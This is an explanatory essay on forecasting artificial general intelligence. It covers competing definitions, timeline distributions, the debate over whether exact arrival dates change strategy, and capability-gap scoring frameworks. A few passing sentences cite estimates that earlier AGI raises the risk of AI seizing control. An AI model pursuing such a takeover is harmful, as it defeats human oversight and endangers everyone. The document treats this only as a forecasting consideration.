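# Whether the arrival date of AGI matters less than how close current systems are to it

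## What it means to forecast AGI by date or by closeness

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ in ways that matter. People who forecast its arrival normally name a year, and such a forecast is called a "timeline". Critics think the year is the wrong thing to argue about. Some say that a few years either way change little about what anyone should do now. Others want forecasters to measure how much ability current systems still lack. Both objections can be summarized as the claim that proximity matters more than timing.

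The slogan has some appeal because people with similar views of present-day AI can forecast very different years for AGI. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. In 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for a strong disagreement about the next few years and couldn't find one. In the joint essay that followed, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both sides expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) within a few years. Both also thought AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. But three *AI 2027* contributors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as the years by which "strong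 AGI", able to do virtually everything people do but faster and more cheaply, was as likely as not to exist. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to keep outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a similar, older disagreement between Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both at the research group Epoch AI. Both considered systems that solved olympiad mathematics problems but did poorly at common-sense planning. Barnett expected AI to drive substantial economic growth in 10 to 15 years. Erdil took the poor planning as a sign that something deep was missing and expected that growth to take 30 to 35 years or more.

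People can also agree on a date but disagree about how close current systems are to AGI or how fast they are improving. In early 2026, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2033, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave the same year for strong AGI. But Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions do. Compared with someone who expects AI to meet a higher bar by 2033, someone who thinks the lower bar will take that long must believe that today's systems lack more or are improving more slowly.

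### Where the finish line is

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it again in 2001, unaware of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) notes that the phrase has since become shorthand for various kinds of very capable AI.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, gives the most worked-out scale. It grades AI on breadth, the range of non-physical tasks a system can do, and depth, how well it does them compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A system counts as "Competent AGI" if it reaches the 50th percentile of those adults on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and the top level requires beating everyone. The lowest level, "Emerging AGI", is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat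 better. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system has to pass.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has a looser version. Hinton told O'Brien (2024), in *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence, but what is AGI*, that the term means AI no worse than humans at "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do". Which humans, Hinton didn't specify. OpenAI's charter of 2018 has an economic test instead: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That wording could take in plumbing and surgery. It also seems to require that somebody deploy the system, since an AI that stays in the laboratory produces no economic value. (OpenAI itself now leans on the term less. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* noted that the principles Sam Altman published in April 2026 mention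 AGI only in passing.)

Morris and colleagues placed several definitions of AGI at different levels on their own scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGI, which puts their threshold at "Emerging". Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, is at "Competent". OpenAI's threshold fits "Exceptional" better. Two forecasters can therefore agree on all the facts while one thinks AGI arrived in 2023 and the other is waiting for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

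In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and people argued about it for months. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as AGI. Hinton complains that people also change the standard. He thinks that twenty years earlier they would happily have accepted a system like GPT-4 as generally intelligent, and says that "now that AI can do that, people want to change the test."

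Why draw the line at the human level at all? Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, gives a practical reason. An AI with narrower abilities than a person's remains a tool that makes people more productive, whereas one that can do almost everything a person does is more like an expansion of the workforce, and could set off much faster growth. (In early 2026 Todd judged that no system met any of four prominent definitions, though models have improved a lot since.)

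A forecast that AGI will arrive in a given year is nearly impossible to check if it doesn't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compares this prediction with an expert panel's forecast that used a strict definition, under which AI must outdo the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast was 2050. It's impossible to tell how much of the 23-year gap comes from different beliefs about AI and how much from different definitions of AGI.

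Even once the ability is defined, "arrival" can mean several events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first existence of a capable system (probably inside the company that built it), its wide use in products and workflows, and measurable changes in productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who sees no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, since the same review found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

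The philosopher Toby Ord thinks dates are still useful despite this vagueness. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly discuss when they'll be inside the cloud and prepare for it, even though they won't be able to name the step at which they entered. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* objected that milestones such as "AI could take over from humanity" are too vague to ground a debate, since people will dispute for years whether AI has passed them. The response was that the milestones are vague, but crisp, verifiable alternatives are hard to find. Both points seem right, so a date's usefulness depends on how far away AGI is. If people could reasonably disagree by three years about when AGI arrived, the difference between 2040 and 2060 still matters, but the difference between 2027 and 2028 may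 not.

### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

Nobody knows what year AGI will arrive, so a careful timeline gives each year a probability. People then summarize the distribution with one or two numbers. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which arrival is as likely as not. The 80% interval runs from the year by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival to the year by which that chance reaches 90%, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the arrival date falls outside it.

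These numbers can differ widely. Ord's example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's mode was 2028, the median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such an AI would exist by the end of 2028, the most likely year.

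The median arrival date is later than the single most likely year because of the shape of the probability curve. AGI can't arrive earlier than now, so the curve has very little room to the left of its peak, while to the right it trails off over decades. Each of those late years is unlikely, but together they hold most of the probability, so less than half has accumulated by the peak.

The long right tail in AGI forecasts partly reflects humility. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander keeps some probability on dates past 2045, mainly because of a lingering worry that his basic view is wrong and partly out of respect for clever people who expect slower change. Ord's forecast for AI powerful enough to transform the world has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away.

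A single year leaves out most of this information. It can also be misread. In the Forethought essay, Ord remarks that academics may mean a named year as a median, while most people take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its medians for AI at the level of top experts had shifted about a year and a half earlier, so Kokotajlo's years above may already be out of date, though the lopsided shape is less likely to change.

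### Gap, pace and date

Behind any date forecast there are two quantities, whether or not the forecaster states them. One is the capability gap: the abilities that current systems still lack, measured against some definition of AGI. The other is the pace at which the gap is closing. They give the date by simple division:

time remaining = capability gap ÷ pace

Here "pace" has to mean the average pace over the whole remaining stretch, which is not necessarily the pace today.

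Suppose a definition of AGI lists 100 skills and the best current system has 60 of them, leaving a gap of 40. If AI gains 10 skills a year, AGI is 4 years away. At 4 a year it is 10 years away, and at 1 a year it is 40 years away. Three forecasters could therefore agree on every test result to date and still name years that are decades apart. The pace could also change. If AI gains 4 skills in the first year and the yearly gain then grows by 50% each year, it closes the gap during the fifth year instead of taking ten. This is why forecasters' dates depend so heavily on whether they expect AI to speed up AI research.

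Dividing the number of remaining skills by the pace of progress gives a second reason for the long right tail, because symmetric uncertainty about the pace produces very skewed uncertainty about the date. Suppose 40 skills remain, and a forecaster's best guess is 6 skills a year but the pace could as easily be 4 higher as 4 lower. The best guess puts AGI a little under 7 years away. The fast pace puts it 4 years away, which is less than 3 years sooner, while the slow pace puts it 20 years away, which is more than 13 years later.

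Real forecasts can have this form too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the original version of the AI Futures Project's model. The forecasters first estimated how much would have to go into an AI before a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. They then projected when AI would reach that point.

Real abilities don't come in lists of 100. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress as a rise in a hypothetical score, an agent's expected performance across all computable tasks or some other very broad set. Burnell and colleagues prefer a profile to a single score. They divide human cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and propose comparing AI with a broad sample of adults on each. If AGI requires all ten, it arrives only when the last one reaches the required level. If a system were one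 year from that level on nine faculties and eight years from it on memory, AGI would be eight years away, even if the system's average score were high.

The pace of AI progress is also hard to forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters, including Todd, had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

### Two claims under one slogan

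"Proximity matters more than timing" can now mean either of two things, and much of the confusion around it comes from sliding between them.

Claim (a) is that AGI is soon enough to act on, so the exact year is secondary. This is a claim about decisions. It requires that AGI is likely within the period for which people ought to be preparing, and that the best preparations are much the same whichever year in that period turns out to be right. The first requirement is itself a rough date forecast, and someone who puts AGI a century away has no reason to accept (a). Neither does someone whose plan takes years to pay off. A ten-year training programme is worth starting if AGI is fifteen years away, but perhaps not if it is five.

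Claim (b) is about evidence. It holds that forecasters should measure the capability gap instead of naming years. It assumes that tests can identify what systems lack more accurately than anyone can predict the pace of progress, and that knowing the gap is useful even without a date. Burnell and colleagues provide the starting point by asking how far AI systems are from matching human cognitive abilities, and they complain that there is no clear framework for answering. Claim (b) doesn't imply that AGI is soon. The gap could be huge, or it could be small but slow to close. If systems lacked five skills and gained one every four years, closing the gap would take 20 years.

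The two kinds of forecast are easy to confuse because "close" can refer to missing abilities or to remaining time. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that "comes close to building AGI" first. The charter's typical trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years," which measures closeness by a median date forecast.

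People can hold either claim without the other. An engineer who expects AGI within five years and distrusts every benchmark could accept (a) and reject (b). A psychologist who expects it in sixty years and thinks careful testing is the only honest way to track progress could accept (b) and reject (a). If benchmark scores prove to be a poor guide to real work, that weakens (b) but has little bearing on (a). If the right policy for 2030 turns out to be quite wrong for 2045, that weakens (a) but not (b), although whoever has to choose between the two policies will then want to estimate how fast AI is progressing as well as how far current systems are from AGI.

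## The case that the exact year changes little

The idea that AGI is close enough to act on, whatever the exact year, is older than the current boom in AI. It began as an answer to people who thought the technology was too distant to worry about. In his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Sam Harris responded to the claim that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said that "50 years is not what it used to be" and argued that, although nobody knows how long it will take to build superhuman AI, even a long wait is little comfort when nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build it safely.

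Harris borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the version Harris told on the radio, which Tingroom transcribed, an alien civilisation tells people that it will arrive in 50 years and that they should get ready. In Russell's own version, from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the aliens email to warn that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns, according to TIME.

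If aliens sent a message saying they would arrive in 30 to 50 years, no sensible person would wait to learn the exact year before preparing. But the message makes arrival certain and sets a latest date, and people who forecast AGI have to argue for both. If the aliens had promised to come some time in the next ten thousand years, putting off preparation would look more reasonable. The analogy also doesn't settle what to do in the meantime, which depends on how much time there is.

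### What its current holders argue

By 2022 the argument had shifted to address people who already took AGI seriously and perhaps spent too much effort on its date. Miles Brundage (2022), then a policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* that most useful actions are the same across any reasonable range of dates. The post's examples were better risk assessment, coordination between AI developers, serious regulation and basic safety research. Brundage accepted that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away, but for dates in between had come to favour what the post calls the "just do reasonable stuff" perspective.

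Brundage recalls that he and his colleagues at OpenAI were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022, but that this didn't help them prepare very much. They still had to analyse each system as it appeared, because they couldn't have anticipated some of the risks, and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts. This is one person's account, but the forecast was good. If a good forecast helped so little, a slightly more precise one may not be worth years of work.

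Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, made a similar argument in 2025 but was more specific about the exception. Greenblatt thought that whether the median estimate is 6 or 15 years away makes little difference to what people should do, but that the chance of very early arrival matters more. For example, a rise from 20% to 50% in the chance that AI fully automates AI research and development within three years could call for a substantial change of strategy. Greenblatt advised leaving most disagreements about dates unresolved, but arguing hard for very short timelines once they look likely enough, for instance more than 25% likely within two years.

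That year, Holly Elmore argued more bluntly that a plan is too fragile to be worth working on if every small update to a forecast upsets it. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI models. Elmore had seen people give up projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which was usually worse. They were treating the median forecast as a deadline, although AGI may well come later and a project can do good for years before its peak.

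In November 2025 a writer on the forum LessWrong stretched the window much further. On this view, it doesn't matter whether artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 5 years or in 20. It only matters that it arrives within your lifetime, which the writer pinned down as before 2080. The danger would be the same if progress stalled for ten years and then resumed. When a commenter objected, the writer conceded that this was only a first approximation and that more specific dates matter a lot for most technical work. The writer had mainly been thinking of laypeople, who balk at "AGI in X years" but readily accept that it will probably come in their lifetime. (Lifetimes vary too. Another commenter put a 20-year-old's chance of dying before 60 at about 9% for women and 15% for men.)

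### The premises

The argument common to these writers goes roughly like this:

1. What is at stake doesn't depend on the year in which AGI arrives.
2. The necessary actions either take so long that people have to start now, or are useful whenever AGI arrives.
3. Better estimates of the year are hard to get.

So people should get on with the actions and stop refining the estimate.

The stakes probably depend on the year, but not enormously. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Assuming AI doesn't seize control, the note estimates that the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and 55–90% more than in the 2045 case. Early arrival makes it more likely that a handful of people end up with most of the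 power, while late arrival gives authoritarian governments more influence over the outcome. Early arrival also raises the risk that AI does seize control, because progress would probably be faster and institutions would have less time to react.

These figures depend on guesses about things nobody can measure. Even if we accept them, the value of the future varies by less than a factor of two. That variation is small enough to ignore when deciding whether to work on AI at all, but it may matter when choosing which danger to work on. Forethought thinks that efforts to prevent an AI takeover do the most good if AGI is 2 to 10 years away, and that efforts to improve the world that follows do the most good if it is more than 10 years away.

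Better estimates are hard to get. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that when its forecasters rebuilt their model that year, improvements to the modelling moved their median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years. New evidence they had seen in the meantime changed their views by less. A median that can move that far because forecasters improved their equations isn't accurate to the year. Toby Ord, who advises planning across many possible dates, doubts in his Forethought essay on broad timelines that the uncertainty will clear up before the events happen.

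Some decisions don't require a precise date. It may be enough to know whether the chance of AGI within three years is closer to 5% or 50%, and evidence can change that estimate without identifying the year.

### How long plans take

The remaining claim, about actions, has a tension in it. If a plan takes a long time, there is more reason to start early, but also a greater chance that AGI will arrive before the plan is finished.

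In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), the LessWrong writer johnswentworth estimates that it would take about 18 months to build, test and deploy the best safety idea available at any given moment. If AGI is further away than that, alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, should be looking for better ideas. Recruitment takes about five years to produce results, since a brilliant newcomer may need three to five years of study before making important progress. On this reasoning, the difference between 10, 30 and 100 years hardly ever changes what anyone should do, though it may matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival.

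This works neatly if people know roughly how long they have. If they don't, every plan has some chance of finishing too late, and a simple model shows how large that chance is. Suppose that in each year AGI has the same chance of arriving, provided it hasn't arrived already. If the median is m years away, there is a 1/2 chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after m years, a 1/4 chance after 2m years, and so on, as with radioactive decay. A plan that needs L years then finishes before AGI with probability

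2^(−L/m)

The table gives the results for Greenblatt's two medians.

| Years the plan needs | Median 6 years away | Median 15 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

The choice of median makes little difference for an 18-month project, but for a ten-year plan the nearer median halves the chance of finishing in time.

Even a halved chance matters only if it changes which plan is best. To be the better choice, a ten-year plan has to do at least 2.2 times as much good as a three-year plan if the median is 6 years away, but only 1.4 times as much if the median is 15 years away. So someone whose ten-year plan would do 1.8 times as much good should choose it only in the second case. If it would do ten times as much good, it is the better choice in both. One commenter on Elmore's post thought that building up skills, organisations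 or a movement could multiply a person's influence by about ten.

Elmore's argument holds for small updates. If the median forecast for AGI moves from 7 years away to 6, the chance of finishing a three-year plan before AGI arrives falls from 0.74 to 0.71, and the chance for a ten-year plan falls from 0.37 to 0.31. Few people should change their plans because of differences that small.

The formula is crude. It leaves out any good a plan does before it is complete, and it assumes that the chance of arrival is the same every year. If that chance rises over time, plans shorter than the median are safer than the table suggests, and longer plans are riskier.

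Still, it shows fairly well which plans the argument covers. The argument mostly holds for plans that take up to about three years and for work that does good from the start, such as assessing the risks of AI systems already in use. It also holds for longer plans if they are so much better than the alternatives that a lower chance of finishing doesn't change their rank. It fails for a decade-long plan that does good only at the end and is only moderately better than something quicker. Some real plans are like this, such as Forethought's example of supporting candidates for junior political offices in the hope that they rise to more influential ones. That support is worth more if AI research is automated in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027.

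The same arithmetic poses a problem for Greenblatt's version. If the yearly chance is constant, moving the median from 15 years away to 6 raises the chance of arrival within three years from 13% to 29%. Greenblatt considers that change in the median minor, but it would more than double the chance of early arrival, which Greenblatt considers important. The position is still coherent, because real forecasts don't have to assume a constant yearly chance. Two people can agree about the next three years and disagree about the twelve after that. But this is a reason to ask forecasters for the chance of early arrival as well as the median, which is still a question about dates.

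### Decisions that do depend on the date

The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Brundage that some measures are expensive enough to use up nearly all the money available to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. His examples included funding a preferred AI company, chip production and US political spending. If AGI is twice as likely to arrive in the next ten years, it's worth spending twice as much on such measures for the same result. In the model above, the chance of arrival within ten years is 37% if the median is 15 years away and 69% if it is 6 years away, so a funder who moved from the first estimate to the second should be willing to spend nearly twice as much.

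Brundage granted that funding for AI companies and computing power could be more sensitive to dates than the policy work the post had in mind, and said he would probably mention it as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the post. In a separate discussion, johnswentworth was skeptical of buying up the chip companies, because competitors would enter the market within perhaps five years and the purchase would only start to make sense if AGI were about that close. That may well be right, but the buyer would then need to know whether AGI is about five years away.

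Shulman also pointed out that AGI's date affects the value of projects unrelated to AI. A technology that takes 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important if the median for AGI is 20 years away (the formula gives 0.35). This assumes that AGI would make the earlier work largely redundant, for instance by inventing something better. If the technology would be just as useful after AGI, the discount doesn't apply.

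Other commenters thought that technical safety work depends on which systems researchers have to make safe. Daniel Paleka replied to johnswentworth that if AGI arrives within 10 years, rather than in 10 to 30, the first dangerous models are more likely to resemble current ones. Methods for inspecting transformers, the design behind today's language models, might fail completely on a different design. johnswentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal but thought researchers should directly study which design will succeed first, since that determines the date and not the reverse.

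Adam Jermyn answered with a thought experiment. If humanity lost the ability to make chips tomorrow, AGI would be much further away, and researchers would have time to discover designs that are now far from practical. Jermyn's argument seems stronger, because a delay can change which design comes first, so an estimate of the date gives some information about the design. Long delays also allow different strategies. A commenter on the "lifetime" post suggested that if superintelligence is far enough away, people could first enhance human intelligence, for example with gene editing or brain implants, and let the enhanced humans work on alignment.

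Someone who wants to specialise in influencing one of the two main US parties has more reason to choose the Republicans if the crucial decisions will fall before January 2029, when the current presidential term ends. Even Elmore's proposal, which is meant to work at almost any date, may depend on timing. A commenter raised another of Shulman's arguments, that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of agreement later, when AI is improving extremely fast and a pause would matter most. Elmore thought that trying to time the push was overcomplicated, and that PauseAI would gain influence by campaigning rather than use it up. If that's true, campaigners should start now whatever the date, but if campaigning does use up their influence, they need some idea of when to use it.

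Brundage later reconsidered the value of forecasting. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage's post on leaving in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024), still described many policy actions as fairly independent of the exact timeline. But Brundage now thought most policymakers won't act unless the situation seems urgent, so somebody has to explain credibly why it is. The LessWrong writer had found that laypeople respond better to "in your lifetime" than to a number of years, and Elmore worries that forecasts frighten newcomers and invite quibbling. All three rely on personal experience. It's quite possible that a date prompts policymakers to act but puts off the public.

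Early arrival is also no longer a remote possibility. In 2022, Brundage gave "probably this century but probably not in the next few years" as an example of a reasonable forecast, and johnswentworth assumed that most forecasters were very confident that nothing dramatic would happen within 18 months. By July 2026, Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, considered fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, though the mid-2030s remained a real possibility. Wiblin also thought that even 2036 would leave the world very little time to prepare, which is the argument Russell and Harris made earlier about a much more distant arrival.

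Well-informed people now disagree about the chance of very early arrival, which Greenblatt singled out in 2025. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from early 2026, Greenblatt's probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 rose from around 15% to a bit below 30%, with a warning that these guesses were unstable. In May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that AI will be capable of fully autonomous research and development by then at more than 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts AI-assisted Nobel discovery within a year* (2026). Their estimates are at least as far apart as 20% and 50%, which Greenblatt had used as an example of a difference big enough to change strategy.

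## The case for measuring what current systems still lack

Greenblatt and Clark both follow AI research closely, yet their odds on full automation of that research by the end of 2028 differ by more than a factor of two. One response is to test AI systems and list what they still can't do, instead of asking people for odds. This is claim (b), that forecasters should measure the capability gap rather than predict the year. Since late 2025, several groups have tried to develop a working method for doing this.

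### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure what current systems lack. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of deep learning's best-known critics. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

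To make that testable, they borrowed the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which shaped most modern IQ tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. They treat each cluster of scores as a sign of one broad ability, such as reasoning or short-term memory, with many narrower skills beneath it.

Hendrycks and colleagues divided 100 points equally among ten broad abilities, then split each ability's 10 points among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know and believe, 1 for planning, and 1 for working out an unstated rule from feedback. A system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI.

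| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

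Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as recalling the name of somebody they met yesterday or the ending of a draft novel from the day before. GPT-5 scored zero on tasks like these because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed afterward. It loses whatever a user tells it by the next session unless something outside the model keeps a record.

Users compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it enormous amounts of text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make AI look more general than it is. Loading a whole codebase into a model's working memory is expensive, and they don't expect it to scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, letting a model search the web hides how often it makes things up when it relies on its training alone.

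The framework is a list of tasks, with no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers. But different graders may give different scores, and new models don't get a score automatically. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a November paper, took its machine scores from the 2025 table. In early 2026 Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, with the right software around it, would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but still fall short of the human level on some of the ten. So the best-known measure of closeness to AGI describes a model from August 2025, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

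### From missing points to a date

GPT-5 lost 43 points, and some would be harder to gain than others. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, and Hiscott classify each gap by the size of the advance needed to close it. "Business-as-usual" gaps need only steady research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, which learned to work through a problem before answering. A "paradigm shift" would reshape the field, as the pretrained transformer did.

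Khoja put nearly everything in the business-as-usual group, mostly because scores were already rising. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. Models did badly on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns, but gained 15 to 40 points when given the same puzzles as text, which suggests their main difficulty was seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did this much less often.

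The exception was long-term memory storage, which Khoja thought needed a standard breakthrough, perhaps a way for models to keep updating their weights as they work. Nothing on the list seemed to need a paradigm shift.

The sorting is weakest for abilities that had shown no progress. On a test of intuitive physics, where a model watches a video and judges whether the events in it are possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Yann LeCun and others think this ability may need a more fundamental advance. Khoja and Hiscott replied that general progress improves many abilities at once, so they wouldn't be surprised if ordinary engineering improved this one too. They may be right, but this is a prediction about pace, and critics of AI forecasts call it the first-step fallacy to assume that future progress will resemble past progress.

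The article is meant to replace "vague speculation" with a diagnosis, but it ends with a forecast. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

A straight line through the two totals gives almost the same median. AI gained 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that pace would gain the next 38 by about September 2028. But two totals can't show whether the pace is steady. Ten of the 30 points came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked entirely, and that initial gain can't be repeated. The projection also depends on memory storage starting to improve, which it didn't do between 2023 and 2025.

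### One profile, several verdicts

Adding up the ten scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. A different rule would rate a mind only by its weakest ability. Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards this rule themselves when they compare intelligence to an engine held back by its worst part. The two rules can give completely different results for the same system, as a few profiles show. Each ability in these profiles is scored from 0% to 100%.

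| Profile | Equal weights | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised to 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Perfect except for no memory storage | 90% | 0% |
| 50% on every ability | 50% | 50% |

If all abilities are weighted equally, AI covered 30% of the whole distance to AGI between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but if the score is set by the weakest ability, it made no progress. The weakest-ability rule also can't give an arrival date, because the formula from the start of this reference would divide the remaining gap by a pace of zero. A modest improvement in memory, worth 3 points under equal weights, would then raise the weakest-ability score from zero to 30%.

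Fourati (2025) proposed a compromise in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. The measure calculates a range of averages, from the ordinary one to much harsher ones that a single low score drags down, and then averages the results. On this measure, GPT-5 drops to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%. Fourati found it encouraging that 24% was close to GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract visual puzzles.

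That agreement hasn't held up. GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, while a system with no memory storage could reach only about 38% on Fourati's measure even if it were perfect at everything else. The harsher averages also break down when any score is exactly zero, so Fourati replaces zero with one millionth. The choice of replacement value matters a lot. The geometric mean, one of the averages in the family, is about 15% for GPT-5 with one millionth and would be 39% with one hundredth.

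Even when the total is just a weighted sum of ability scores, someone has to choose the weights. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings are reasonable. They also warn that a system that scored 90% in total with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they advise reporting the score for each ability along with the total.

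The profile is more informative than any of these totals. But the ten abilities may not be the ones that matter most for a given decision, and no weighting can fix that. A tenth of the score is for speed, including reaction time and how fast the system can draw circles with a mouse. An AI could fail at that and still do all the work of an AI research laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this possibility by listing "Recursive AI", which could run the whole cycle of AI research without people, among the systems that might arrive before or after AGI. Someone waiting for 100% could therefore miss the development that Greenblatt and Clark are trying to forecast.

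### Comparing AI with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a profile of ten faculties with no total score. They thought existing proposals covered too little of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. Under their plan, the AI and a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of people the AI beats. The tasks should be secret, so that no model has trained on the answers, and an outside party should check the results.

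Their list of ten has separate entries for attention, learning, and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking. Speed isn't on the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they want evaluators to measure it too.

Requiring an AI to beat the median adult on all ten faculties is stricter than it sounds, because most adults would fail the same test. If the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so the true share is higher, but it can't be more than half.

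The framework from Burnell and colleagues is so far mainly a plan. They illustrate it with profiles of hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The framework can't yet be used to measure how close any real system is to AGI.

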